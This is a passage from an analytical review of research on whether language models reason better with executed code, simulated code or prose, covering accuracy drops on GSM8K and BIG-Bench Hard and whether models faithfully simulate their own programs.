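| | Simulated minus prose | Executed minus simulated | Executed minus prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, final answer | −42.4 | +48.8 | +6.4 |
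| Li and colleagues, final answer | −41 | +49 | +8 |
| Li and colleagues, state traces | −18 | +26 | +8 |
| Tong and colleagues | +0.15 | +31.47 | +31.6 |

In the first two rows, most of the drop from Python to simulation is the amount by which simulation falls below prose. The form of simulation can change the drop greatly without affecting Python's gain over prose. In the two rows from Li and colleagues, switching from final answers to state traces cut the drop from 49 points to 26, while the gain stayed at 8, because neither the Python score nor the prose score depends on how the model simulates.

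In Ye and colleagues' experiment with equations, the accuracy drop shrank from 48 points to 8.5 when the prompt let the same network solve them in sentences. This more than fivefold reduction came from editing the prompt, so the drop does not measure what the network could compute.

Accuracy can drop under simulation even when running the programs in an interpreter gives no gain over prose reasoning. On BIG-Bench Hard, GPT-3.5 scored 11 points lower when it simulated its programs than when it reasoned in prose, and using an interpreter raised its score by the same 11 points.

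Stronger models also have little room to improve on GSM8K. In few-shot tests by Sprague and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B solved 96.1 percent of the problems in prose and 39.1 percent when it answered directly. An interpreter could add at most 3.9 points to the prose score. If final-answer simulation did little better than direct answering, as it did for the older models, accuracy would still drop by more than 50 points.

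In the study by Tong and colleagues, by contrast, the models did as badly in prose as in simulation, so the interpreter's gain over prose is as large as the accuracy drop. This is probably because simulation included step-by-step reasoning in words, which put the models at no obvious disadvantage compared with prose, and because many of the tasks need long or intricate calculation, which the six models could not do reliably in either form. On these tasks, using an interpreter raised the models' accuracy by about 31 points, but Codex's drop on GSM8K cannot be taken as the interpreter's gain over prose in the same way.

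### From the drop to a limit

Some researchers go further and read the drop as evidence about the network itself. Gao and colleagues' statement that models are incapable of executing their plans is an example. Sprague and colleagues make a more cautious claim, that models are "limited by their ability to execute and track steps" in comparison with symbolic solvers. Going from a difference between two scores to a limit on what the network can compute takes several assumptions:

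1. The model formulates the problem equally well in both conditions.
2. When it simulates, the model works from its program.
3. The prompt lets the network compute as well as it can.
4. The errors that remain come from a limit of the network, and not from its training or from how much it could write before answering.

If all four premises hold, the accuracy drop measures what the network cannot compute. Each premise rules out a different explanation for the drop, so the argument fails if any one of them is false.

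Equal formulation is the easiest premise to satisfy. Tong and colleagues' study guarantees it by design. In the GSM8K experiments it is only plausible, but other evidence suggests that formulation is not the main difficulty there. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the two skills separately on GSM8K and on SVAMP, a collection of one-step word problems, using Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

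One of their questions concerns Weng, who earns 12 dollars an hour and works for 50 minutes. To test formulation, they asked for the expression 12 × (50/60) without its value, or they replaced the numbers in the question with letters and asked for *x* × (*y*/60). To test calculation, they gave the model the expression and asked for its value. Without written steps, the models made consistently fewer errors in formulating the problem than in calculating the answer. But with letters in place of numbers, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model still formulated only 45.7 percent of the problems correctly, and the largest Qwen model 76.8 percent.

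The premise that the model works from its program is harder to check, because the model is also given the question. It could write a program and then answer the question without using it. The mis-simulation rate would then measure how often the model fails to solve the question by other means, rather than how well it executes code.

The overlap in Tong and colleagues' data is not enough to establish that the models' answers depended on their programs. The models gave the right answer for 32 percent of their correct programs and for only 3 percent of the wrong ones. That pattern would appear if the answers depended on the programs, but also if some problems were simply easier than others. A model that ignored its code would still tend to succeed on easy problems, and those are also the ones for which it writes correct programs. The tie between prose and simulation is compatible with both explanations.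 Separating them takes an experiment that changes the program and keeps the question the same.

Gao and colleagues' scores show that the third premise, that the prompt lets the network compute as well as it can, is false for final-answer simulation on GSM8K. Codex succeeded with the interpreter but failed in simulation on at least 48.8 percent of the problems, and it solved 65.6 percent in prose. These figures add up to 114.4 percent, so at least 14.4 percent of the problems, or about 190 of the 1,319, must be in both groups. On those, Codex found the right answer in prose and wrote a program that gave the right answer when Python ran it, but failed when it had to state a program's output immediately. The network could evidently do the calculation when it could write down the steps.

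Cheng and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because a model given a finished expression only has to calculate. When four of their models could write out their steps, their accuracy in evaluating the expressions rose by 58.7 points on average, and by at least 51.2 for each model. Accuracy in formulating problems rose by only 6.7 points with letters and 17.6 with numbers. Written steps therefore helped mostly with calculation, which final-answer simulation makes the model do without them. A low score on an immediate answer may show what the network can compute in the few forward passes that produce that answer, but it cannot show what the network could compute if it wrote out its steps.

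The premise is more plausible for state traces and for the experiment on 40 tasks, where the models did write out intermediate results. But a model can still summarize a hundred-step loop in one sentence and then guess the result. Also, text-davinci-003 did better on GSM8K with prose than with state traces.

A model may still give wrong outputs even with the best prompt anyone can find. Calling this a limit of the network could mean that the model in its present state gets the answer wrong, which only restates the score. It could also mean that no amount of training and no number of written steps would let a network of that design get it right. A single model's accuracy cannot establish this stronger claim, because its training may have included very few examples of programs being executed.

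A comparison between two versions of a model comes closer to testing it. In *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*, Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) had models write solutions to competitive programming problems and then predict what those solutions would print. The official version of Meta's CWM, which had already been trained on execution traces, was right 57.7 percent of the time on one set of problems and 68.6 percent on another. A new version, which they trained from the same base model both to solve such problems and to predict the output of solutions, scored 80.2 and 86.5 percent.

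These scores cover all the programs a model wrote, including the wrong ones, so the share of wrong predictions is not quite the mis-simulation rate used in the identity. Each version also predicted the output of its own solutions, and one version's programs may have been easier to follow than the other's. Even so, Maimon and colleagues cut the share of wrong predictions by more than half on both problem sets, from 42.3 to 19.8 percent and from 31.4 to 13.5 percent. The two versions have the same architecture, so an architectural limit cannot explain the difference between them.

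## Whether code helps when nobody runs it

The accuracy drop measures how well a model calculates only if the model formulates the problem equally well with and without an interpreter. Checking this requires a more exact definition of formulation than most of the experiments give, and evidence on whether code is a good notation for a model that has to work out the answer itself.

### What formulation includes

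Formulating a question means turning it into a program or plan. The formulation is correct if carrying out every step correctly would give the right answer, which is 3,610 bags for the pen problem. A program can be a correct formulation even if it includes a step that Python can't run, such as `is_fruit(object)`, which Li and colleagues left to the model.

Formulation in this sense involves three different things:

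- *Understanding the question.* In the pen problem, the model has to realize that the shop packs only the pens it has not sold.
- *Breaking it into steps.* The same plan can take three short lines or a single long one, `(847 * 36 - 5219) // 7`.
- *Notation.* The plan can be in Python, equations or ordinary sentences.

A model can misread a question, or it can understand the question but translate it incorrectly into code. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 school word problems to solve in prose, with a single executed program, and with code that it wrote and ran one step at a time. On one problem, all three methods gave about 162 every time, but the right answer was 342. An error that appears with all three methods probably comes from misreading the question. On altered versions of another problem, about corn and cannoli, both code methods failed 9 times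 out of 11, while prose failed only twice. The model could evidently understand that question but often made mistakes when translating it into code.

### Whether both conditions use the same program

Gao and colleagues' prompts for the two conditions look almost the same, except that the simulation prompt has an answer line after each example program. The model writes its program before its answer, so only these extra lines could have changed the programs it wrote.

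When Gao and colleagues shuffled the examples in Codex's prompt, its executed accuracy on GSM8K hardly changed, with a standard deviation of 0.16 points over three orderings. But accuracy fell by as much as 24 points when they changed how the example programs were written. An extra line after the program doesn't change the program's style, so I would expect it to have a small effect, but nobody ran the programs from the simulated condition to check.

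Tong and colleagues used the same programs in both conditions, so differences between programs can't explain the drop they measured. But the result applies only to the kind of program their prompt produced. A model told that it will have to explain its code in words might write different code from one told that Python will run it.

### Planning takes computation too

Two further tests by Gao and colleagues suggest that even in the executed condition, the network itself does a good deal of computing before the interpreter starts.

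In one of them, each example program was a single expression. The problem about the boy's toys became `return 5 + 2 + 2`, with no separate lines for what each parent gave him. Python still ran every program that Codex wrote, but accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.0 to 47.8 percent. (Gao and colleagues write that this is the level of direct prompting, but direct prompting scores 19.7 percent in their own table.)

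The interpreter was equally good at arithmetic in both versions, so the 24 lost points must come from worse programs. The pen problem suggests why. The one-line version begins with a bracket, which the model has to write before any number. By then it must have worked out, within its forward passes, that a multiplication and a subtraction come before the division. With three lines, it can work out one step at a time and then refer back to the variable `left`.

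The other test replaced meaningful variable names with single letters, so that `money_initial = 23` became `a = 23`. Accuracy with the code executed fell from 71.8 to 59.0 percent, below the 63.1 percent for prose, even though the interpreter did all of the code's arithmetic. Adding comments such as "number of bagels bought" raised accuracy to 69.0 percent. Comments and variable names don't affect what Python computes, so they can only have helped the model, presumably by reminding it what each number stood for.

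One-line programs lack both separate steps and names for intermediate results. Programs with separate steps but meaningless names did about 11 points better. That difference is only a rough estimate of how much the steps alone help, because the two tests had slightly different baselines.

How much code helps also depends on how well the model knows it. Gao and colleagues ran three generations of an OpenAI model trained mainly on ordinary text:

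| Percent correct | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 26.5 | 46.9 | 65.3 |
| Executed | 8.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

The oldest model did three times as well when reasoning in prose as when using an interpreter, because it could not write the programs. This kind of planning limit lowers accuracy both when the code is executed and when the model simulates it, so the drop in accuracy between the two may not reveal the limit.

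### Larger numbers and longer plans

When Codex reasoned in prose, it did far worse on GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger numbers, than on the original. To find out whether the larger numbers hurt only its arithmetic or also confused it about what to do, Gao and colleagues compared 25 pairs of prose solutions to the same questions with small and large numbers. The reasoning was nearly identical in 16 pairs, and they concluded that the main failure was arithmetic.

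In one of these questions, about a rink with 75 bumper cars, the number of red cars was changed from 12 to 9,318,738. The model used the same plan even though it now led to a negative number of yellow cars, and then got the last subtraction wrong by about nine million.

With only 25 pairs, the true share of unchanged plans could plausibly be between 45 and 80 percent. The labeling is also lenient. In one pair marked as identical, about contact lenses at 10 percent off, only the solution with large numbers applies the discount.

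For 71 percent of the questions in GSM-Hard, the answer key comes from the program that had solved the original question. Codex would have got all of these right if it had written the same program again. It scored 61.2 percent on the whole set, so the larger number seems to have changed the program on at least 10 percent of the questions. This effect on formulation is small compared with the 42-point drop in score when the model reasoned in prose.

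In *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, Liu and Ran (2026) separated the two kinds of difficulty. They generated 2,000 word problems from arithmetic expressions with two to six operations on numbers of three to six digits. Versions with shorter and longer numbers use the same operations in the same order. Models answered either in prose or by writing a program that an interpreter then ran. The programs were in Lean, a language best known for computer-checked proofs.

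Longer numbers reduced accuracy mainly for solutions written in prose. On problems with six operations, Qwen3.5-27B scored 87 percent in prose with three-digit numbers and 21 percent with six-digit numbers. When it wrote programs that were then executed, it scored 95 and 92 percent. The model could evidently still plan the six-digit calculations, at least in code, even though it usually failed to carry them out in prose.

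More operations could also make the programs themselves worse. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 86.5 percent with Lean on problems with two operations and 44.0 percent on problems with four. The share of its programs that ran fell only from 98.3 to 96.3 percent. Since Lean does not miscalculate, nearly all of the additional wrong answers came from programs that ran without errors but computed the wrong thing.

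The choice of programming language made little difference. On 500 questions with six-digit numbers, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.0 percent with Python, 94.6 percent with Lean and 38.4 percent in prose. The prose score may be somewhat too low, because Liu and Ran cut prose answers off at 256 tokens but allowed programs 384. They also didn't have the models simulate running their own programs, so the results do not show how well the models would have predicted the output.

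When the arithmetic is easy, the advantage of executed code disappears. Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of problems from GSM-Symbolic, a version of GSM8K with changed names and numbers. The model solved 97.9 percent of the originals and 96.6 percent of the altered problems in prose, and 97.2 and 95.5 percent with a single executed program, so there were few errors for an interpreter to prevent. It failed the altered versions of 31 problems it had solved with code and 18 it had solved in prose, but the differences among the three methods were not statistically significant.

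Kutakh also cites results from GSM-Plus, another altered version of GSM8K, which show the same pattern more strongly. When the numbers in the questions changed, scores fell 11.8 percent for methods that write programs and 14.0 percent for prose. When irrelevant information was added, which an interpreter can't help a model filter out, scores fell 40.6 to 43.9 percent for programs and 31.8 to 39.4 percent for prose.

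### Code that the model only reads

An interpreter ran the code in all of these tests, so they cannot show whether code helps a model that works without one. The best evidence that it can comes from tasks with almost no arithmetic. *Code Prompting Elicits Conditional Reasoning Abilities in Text+Code LLMs* (Puerto, Tutek and colleagues, 2024) studied questions that depend on conditional rules, such as those that determine whether someone is eligible for a visa.

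The method has two stages. The model first rewrites the question and the accompanying document as code, with a variable for each important fact and an `if` block for each condition, and keeps the original sentences as comments. A second prompt gives the model this code and asks it to reason and answer in ordinary language. This is looser than the simulated condition because the model uses the code as a restatement of the problem and does not have to predict its output. In the comparison condition, the model reasons in the same way from the original text.

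Code did better in 11 of 15 comparisons, which covered three models on five tests each. The scores are F1, which here measures how well a model's answers match the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-3.5 gained most on BoardgameQA, a set of puzzles whose rules can conflict. Its score rose from 27.8 to 50.3 on the puzzles that take three steps of reasoning. On ShARC, a set of questions about rules drawn from conversations, its score fell from 63.0 to 55.0. It gained only two points on ConditionalQA, where the documents are longer and the language matters more.

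Puerto and colleagues then changed the code in several ways to find out what had helped GPT-3.5. They report how far each version fell below the full code prompt. Subtracting those losses from the gain of the full prompt gives the approximate gain of each version over plain text:

| Points gained over plain text | ConditionalQA | BoardgameQA, 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full code prompt | 1 | 15 | 22 | 16 |
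| Code translated back into sentences | −4 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Code with meaningless names | −1 | 9 | 17 | 12 |
| Unrelated code, original text kept | −2 | 8 | 13 | 6 |
| Code without the original text | – | −1 | 6 | 11 |

Puerto and colleagues conclude that code syntax itself improves reasoning, because the version translated back into sentences scored lower on every test. But on BoardgameQA the translated version kept at least three quarters of the gain. Most of the benefit there seems to have come from restating the rules one by one with explicit conditions, which can also be done in English. The 1 to 5 points attributed to the syntax are hard to distinguish from noise, because each altered version ran only once and the full code prompt's scores on these puzzles had standard deviations of 1 to 4 points over two runs.

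Prompts padded with code unrelated to the question still beat plain text by 6 to 13 points on BoardgameQA, which no theory of better representation would predict. Part of the explanation may be that GPT-3.5 chose "not enough information" too often when given plain text, a tendency that Puerto and colleagues suggest code prompts may counteract. The plain-text scores on the two harder levels also had standard deviations of 10 and 13 points across runs, so the gains in the table are approximate.

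Another experiment stopped GPT-3.5 after each step of reasoning and asked it for the current value of every key fact. On questions it went on to answer correctly, it got 39 to 71 percent of these values wrong when it worked from text and 4 to 15 percent wrong when it worked from code. The two tests were not quite the same, though. With text the model had to judge whether a statement was true, and with code it had to give the value of a named variable, which may be easier to look up.

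### Tracing a program that does not exist

*Watch Your Steps* (Cohen and Cohen, 2024) prompts the model with execution traces but no program. It rewrites the worked examples in chain-of-thought prompts for BIG-Bench Hard as traces of function calls. In an example that asks whether a sentence about a soccer player scoring a touchdown is plausible, the trace shows `sport_for('Santi Cazorla')` returning "soccer", then a similar call for the touchdown, then a call that compares the two sports. The prompt describes what each function does but doesn't include its code, and nobody could write a complete program for a function like `sport_for`. The model has to write the same kind of trace for a new question.

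On all 23 tasks, a Claude Sonnet model averaged 86.4 percent with these traces and 85.5 percent in prose. Traces were significantly better on three tasks and significantly worse on two:

| Percent correct | Prose | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Adjective order | 85.8 | 97.9 |
| Closing brackets | 62.7 | 76.2 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 73.7 | 87.9 |
| Geometric shapes | 53.3 | 40.0 |
| Logical deduction | 96.3 | 87.9 |

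Text-davinci-003 had scored 0 percent on arithmetic and 1 percent on brackets with the state traces of Li and colleagues. The newer model is much stronger, but the traces are different too. Cohen and Cohen's traces averaged 26 steps for an arithmetic question and 43 for a bracket question, so they spread the work over many written steps instead of hiding it in a single line of code. This fits the earlier suspicion that state traces failed on these tasks because they left out the work. Results on geometric shapes were poor in both experiments.

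The most striking success of code without an interpreter was on temporal sequences, where text-davinci-003 scored 99 percent when it simulated its programs and 60 percent when it reasoned in prose. The later Claude model showed no such gain because it already scored 100 percent in prose. With traces, it scored 96.8 percent.

Weaker models often did worse with the formal notation. On a subset of six tasks, four of the five open models that Cohen and Cohen tested scored 9 to 13 points lower with traces than with prose. As with text-davinci-001 and Python, a notation that a model handles badly hurts performance more than it helps.

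The traces also make errors easier to locate. Cohen and Cohen checked every trace that led to a wrong answer in one portion of the data. In 77.8 percent of them, at least one step returned a wrong result. In the other 22.2 percent, each step was correct for the inputs it received, but the model took the wrong steps or, more often, copied a value from the wrong place. More than 80 percent of this second group came from three tasks: brackets, geometric shapes and judging whether arguments are valid. So the model mostly chose the right steps. But the split probably understates planning errors, because traces with both kinds of error were counted only in the first group.

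### Turning code back into prose

In contrast to these scattered gains, Tong and colleagues found that prose and simulation nearly tied. Many of their tasks need long calculations, whereas Puerto and colleagues used rules written in ordinary language, which are difficult because the model has to keep track of conditions. Both results could be right if code helps a model organize a set of rules but does little for a long calculation. In Tong and colleagues' data, simulation led by more than a point only on binary search, where it scored 28.6 percent against 22.4 for prose, but that group has just 35 problems.

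Tong and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument that code should be at least as good as prose. They represent a written solution as a list of numbers. One part, the core, holds everything that determines the answer, and the rest describes the surface, such as wording and layout. Prose and code share the same core, but prose has some extra random variation η in its surface, because people can phrase the same step in many ways. A simple linear predictor gives the surface features some weights *v*. Its expected squared error on prose then exceeds its error on code by

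```
vᵀ E[η ηᵀ] v
```

which can never be negative. Code wins or ties, whatever the weights.

Some evidence suggests that prose varies more than code. In 20 questions about rows of colored objects, Gao and colleagues found that Codex's prose called the right-most object "the fifth item" in one place and "the last item" in another, while its code consistently used `objects[-1]`. But the result depends on assuming that the extra words carry no information about the answer. Gao and colleagues' test with comments gives reason to doubt that assumption, because the comments raised accuracy by ten points even though Python ignores them, at least when the model was writing the program.

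Tong and colleagues tested the argument on three real models, giving each 1,000 problems under three conditions: the question alone, the question with the model's own prose reasoning, and the question with a prose translation of the model's own code. If code leaves out something useful, the translation should help less than the original prose. Both kinds of reasoning helped compared with the question alone, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. They conclude that code contains what a model needs to answer the question.

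Their appendix gives more detail for Claude Haiku 4.5, and there the translation did worse every time. They varied the number of example translations in the prompt:

| Examples for the translator | Question alone | With own prose | With translated code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 42.4 | −13.3 |
| 1 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 45.8 | −9.9 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 49.6 | −6.1 |
| 3 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 48.5 | −7.2 |
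| 4 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 49.4 | −6.3 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 55.7 | 50.0 | −5.7 |
| 10 (main experiment) | 39.0 | 56.5 | 52.0 | −4.5 |

The first six rows use the same smaller set of problems, so they are not six independent confirmations. The 4.5-point gap in the main experiment was not statistically significant, but it is too large to count as evidence of equality. The gap shrank by more than half as the translator was given more examples, so some of it reflects bad translation rather than anything missing from the code.

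I doubt notation explains the remaining gap. A model that reasons in prose usually writes down results as it goes, and its reasoning may already contain the final answer. A program contains none of the values it will compute, and neither does a faithful translation of it. For the pen problem, the model's own prose would include 30,492 and 25,273, whereas the translated program would contain only instructions to multiply, subtract and divide. A fairer comparison would first remove the calculated values from the prose or add them to the translation.

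## Whether the model follows its own program

The argument that the accuracy drop shows a limit on the network assumes that the model works from its code, but the question is usually still in the model's context. Testing this assumption requires different experiments from those that measure how well a model calculates.

### Faithful simulation

A simulation is faithful if the predicted output depends on the code as written, so that when an edit changes the real output, the prediction changes too. But a model can also predict the output without following the code. It might work out the answer from the question, assume from the name `sort_list` that a function returns a sorted list, or recognize a familiar algorithm and give its usual result.

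In the pen problem, changing the minus sign to a plus separates these cases:

```
pens = 847 * 36
left = pens + 5219
answer = left // 7
```

Python now outputs 5,101. A faithful simulator should too, while a model that answers from the question rather than the program will still output 3,610. Both would output 3,610 for the original program, so their accuracy scores would not reveal the difference.

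A model can simulate a program faithfully and still get the wrong answer. A model that answers 5,111 has probably followed the altered program but made a mistake in the division. Faithful simulation also doesn't have to go line by line. A model can skip lines that don't affect the result, or replace a loop that adds 2 ten times with one multiplication, and its answer will still depend on the code.

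### Two controls

One control is to give the model only the program, without the question. Names like `num_apples_in_basket` can still reveal much of the question, so a stricter version also replaces the names and removes the comments. The other control is to change the program so that its output no longer answers the question. This is more informative because wrong answers can also help show whether the model followed the program. In the pen problem, an answer of 3,610 suggests that the model worked from the question, while 5,101 suggests that it followed the code.

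Neither the experiments that measured accuracy drops on GSM8K nor those by Tong and colleagues used either control. The model always had the question, and nobody edited its program before it predicted the output.

Both controls come from research on how well models predict the output of code in general. La Malfa, Weinhuber and colleagues (2024), in *Code Simulation Challenges for Large Language Models*, altered well-known algorithms and removed their names. Gu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Counterfeit Conundrum*, hid the question and used programs that were already faulty. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) describes a more radical version that changes what the programming language's symbols mean and gives the model the new rules. It also cites a finding that nonsense or misleading names made CodeBERT, an older model, substantially worse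 at analyzing code.

### Programs with nothing to recall

La Malfa and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B. Their simplest programs were lists of up to 50 instructions such as `a1 += a2`, with no loops. These programs solved no recognizable problem and contained no familiar algorithm, so a model could get the output right only by using the code or by luck. GPT-4 and Llama 3 simulated them reliably and GPT-3.5 did somewhat worse, while the other three models failed even on short ones. The better models of 2024 could therefore follow code when they had no other clues to the output. Most errors came in replies that gave the result without a trace of the execution.

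In another test, only 5 to 20 of a program's 20 or 30 lines affected the variable that the model had to report. GPT-4 and Llama 3 could take advantage of this. GPT-4's accuracy fell more steeply than GPT-3.5's as the relevant lines came to make up nearly the whole program, which suggests that GPT-4 had been skipping the irrelevant ones.

Some errors also show that a model was reading the code. In one program, GPT-4 had to find the final value of `a4`, which the program copies from `a3` when `a3` is 20. GPT-4 simulated the program incorrectly and answered 22, because it first applied two additions to `a3` that come later in the program.

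La Malfa and colleagues also gave models several programs that compute the same thing in different ways, and told the models the results should agree. A model that simulated each program separately could have used any disagreement to catch its mistakes. GPT-4 did no better with the extra programs, and GPT-3.5 did much worse.

The clearest signs of recall came from sorting. GPT-3.5 simulated eight sorting routines on lists of 10 to 40 numbers. It did better on well-known routines than on rare ones, and its accuracy varied little with list length. On the longest lists GPT-3.5, unlike GPT-4, wrote much less than on shorter ones and just gave the numbers in order, which La Malfa and colleagues call "lazy execution".

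All correct sorting routines return the same list for a given input, so a model that ignores the code can still score well. Its mistakes may reveal that it didn't follow the code. A GPT model simulating bubble sort was given a list with four 58s and returned a list with only three. Bubble sort only swaps neighboring numbers, so no step could have removed a 58. The model had more likely written out an ordered list from scratch.

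### Familiar programs with a small change

To test for recall directly, La Malfa and colleagues paired five standard programs with altered versions:

| Standard program | Altered version |
|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | Padovan numbers, which add different earlier terms |
| Bubble sort, smallest first | Bubble sort, largest first |
| Sum of the whole numbers below *n* | Even numbers added, odd numbers subtracted |
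| Whether *n* is prime | Whether *n* + 1 is prime |
| Sum of a Collatz sequence | Sum of its even numbers only |

The researchers gave the functions meaningless names and ran 50 simulations of each. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 were accurate on the standard programs and significantly worse on the altered ones. Prompting the models to simulate each instruction in turn and report the trace helped in almost every case, but only slightly.

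This result is consistent with recall but doesn't prove it. Some of the altered programs require more computation, such as checking whether each number is even before adding it. A model might also have learned a formula for the standard sum but not for the altered one. The best evidence would be the share of wrong answers that match the standard program's output, but La Malfa and colleagues report only accuracy. Reversing the order of a sort is the fairest of the five changes because the amount of computation stays the same.

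A further version of the descending sort may be more revealing than they intended. It replaces the swap with two lines. If *a* and *b* stand for two neighboring numbers in the list, they amount to this:

```
a = max(a, b)
b = min(a, b)
```

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored zero on this program, which La Malfa and colleagues attribute to its more convoluted routine. As printed, however, the program does not sort. The first line overwrites a number that the second line needs, so the list [1, 2] becomes [2, 2] instead of [2, 1]. If the reference answers came from running this code, a model that assumed it was a descending sort and sorted the list perfectly would nearly always be marked wrong, so a score of zero is about what one would expect from models that go by a program's apparent purpose.

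### Faulty programs run as if they were correct

Gu, Li and colleagues studied what they call counterfeit programs: wrong programs that a model plausibly writes and that pass some weak check. For HumanEval, a collection of short Python problems, a wrong program counted as counterfeit if it passed more than 10 percent of the tests. The programs came from three families of open models. The researchers removed the problem statement, filtered out programs with complex arithmetic, and asked models to predict each program's output for a given input, even if the function was incorrect.

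A counterfeit program gives the right output for some inputs and a wrong one for others. The models predicted the output of these programs much better on inputs where the program was right. On the other inputs, every model except GPT-4 frequently predicted the output that a correct program would have produced, sometimes more often than the actual output. GPT-4 made this mistake less often, but still for a sizable number of programs.

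GPT-4 made one of its errors on `correct_bracketing`, a function that should check whether the brackets in a string match. The faulty version begins by returning False if the string contains any closing bracket, so it returns False for "()". GPT-4 identified a closing bracket in the string but reasoned that the condition did not apply because the bracket came after an opening one, which is a sensible rule for matching brackets but isn't in the program.

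In another example, GPT-4 seems to have followed a comment instead of the code. The comment describes a search for a number whose count equals its value, while the code accepts a number whose count is at least its value. For a list with two 1s and four 4s, the code returns 1. GPT-4 answered 4, which fits the comment.

So hiding the question was not enough, because names and comments in the program could still reveal it. The inputs that expose a fault may also be harder, which would lower accuracy on them even if the model simulated the program faithfully. Harder inputs do not easily explain why so many wrong answers matched the correct program's output, but a model that overlooked only the faulty line would give the same answers.

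### The same function in different code

A third kind of test changes the code but keeps its output the same. A model that answers from the question, or from its idea of what the function does, should be equally accurate on every version. Gao, Peng and Ren (2025), in *ReMind*, in effect ran this test, although their aim was to find out whether models have trouble with each other's code. They kept only the problems for which all five of their models had written a correct program, then had each model predict the outputs of all five programs.

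A prediction counted only if the model got every test input right. On 152 HumanEval problems, with an average of about seven test inputs each, the results were:

| Percent correct, by author of the code | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | o1, low effort | o1, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 55.3 | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 53.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.9 | 85.5 | 52.6 | 48.7 | 55.3 |
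| DeepSeek-R1 | 67.1 | 89.5 | 92.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
| o1, low effort | 76.3 | 81.6 | 84.2 | 96.1 | 92.1 |
| o1, high effort | 77.6 | 78.9 | 86.8 | 88.2 | 97.4 |

Each row shows one model's predictions. Every model did best on its own code. DeepSeek-V3 scored more than 30 points lower on any other model's code, even though all five programs for a problem return the same outputs on the tests, so its answers must have depended partly on the code. But it may not have followed the code faithfully, since unfamiliar code could also distract a model that mostly predicts from the function's purpose.

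When DeepSeek-V3 first rewrote the other models' programs in its own style, its average on them rose from 52.6 to 57.9 percent. This gain recovers only a small part of the loss, though Gao, Peng and Ren take it as evidence that coding style causes most of the loss. The rewriting may also have introduced errors.

These figures are also relevant to mis-simulation, because every program here was correct. GPT-4o mini failed on 44.7 percent of the problems when simulating its own code, but a problem counted as solved only if the model got every input right. If its errors on different inputs were independent, it could score 55.3 percent by getting about 92 percent of individual inputs right. On 328 harder problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, the models scored between 42.1 and 64.0 percent on their own code, but they had to get about 15 inputs right per problem.

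One of DeepSeek-V3's errors must have come from the code. It had written a function that counts the numbers greater than 10 whose first and last digits are both odd. When the model simulated this function, it wrongly counted −33, because a later line takes the absolute value of a number before reading its digits. The program never reaches that line for −33, and the task doesn't involve absolute values.

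Gu, Li and colleagues had found no sign that models treat their own programs differently from other models' programs. They tested mostly older models, which did not write out their steps, and half of the programs were faulty. Either difference might explain the disagreement.

### What goes wrong in written traces

The steps a model writes down give some further evidence of whether it is following the code. Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, gave four reasoning models 427 programs with 12 inputs each. The models were DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4, and their accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 percent depending on the dataset and the type of input. Three of the researchers labeled the failures independently, and three others reviewed the labels. Adding up their counts for valid inputs gives 1,400 errors in nine classes:

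| Class of error | Count | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 670 | Working out 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 |
| Indexing | 127 | Treating the wrong items of a list as the current ones |
| Misreported output | 116 | Reaching "aaayyyaba" but reporting "aaayyyaab" |
| Skipped statements | 113 | Leaving out updates inside a loop |
| Unchecked facts or faulty logic | 99 | Stopping at a factor without checking that it is prime |
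| Misread input | 97 | Getting the length of a string wrong |
| Control flow | 89 | Judging a false condition to be true |
| Misjudged built-in function | 55 | Giving the wrong hash for a string |
| Hallucination | 34 | Reporting a time-out that never happened |

(Abdollahi and colleagues write that control flow and indexing errors come next after computation, but control flow is only seventh in their own counts.)

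Nearly half of the errors are computation errors, and most of these look like mistakes made while following the program. Skipped statements and hallucinated values cast more doubt on whether the model follows its program, but together they make up only about a tenth of the errors.

A follow-up experiment gives more direct evidence that the written steps matter. For 439 computation errors, Abdollahi and colleagues gave the model the correct part of its reasoning and the correct value for the step that had gone wrong, then asked for a new answer. This fixed 258 of the errors (59 percent). In those cases the final answer probably depended on the intermediate value, as it should in a faithful simulation. However, the experiment had no comparison group in which the model simply tried again, so some of the errors might have disappeared without the corrected value.

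The study cannot show how often models answered from what a program appeared to be for instead of following its code. Every program was a correct reference solution, so a model that recognized the problem and ignored the code would have been marked right. The 1,400 errors exclude any case where this approach produced the correct answer.

### When ignoring the program helps

Following a program faithfully is a disadvantage if the program is wrong. *DUET* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes use of this to predict the correct output for a programming problem and a test input, which is useful for checking code. One approach is to generate a program and run it. In *DUET*'s alternative, the model writes pseudocode, an outline of the algorithm that a computer can't run, and then simulates its execution.

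When the code GPT-4 Turbo generated was correct, running it always gave the right output, while simulating pseudocode did so 86.7 percent of the time. On problems where the code failed at least one test, running it gave the right output 39.4 percent of the time, and simulating pseudocode did so 53.9 percent of the time. Simulation was often more accurate than real execution on runs of up to about 100 steps, but it became less reliable on longer runs.

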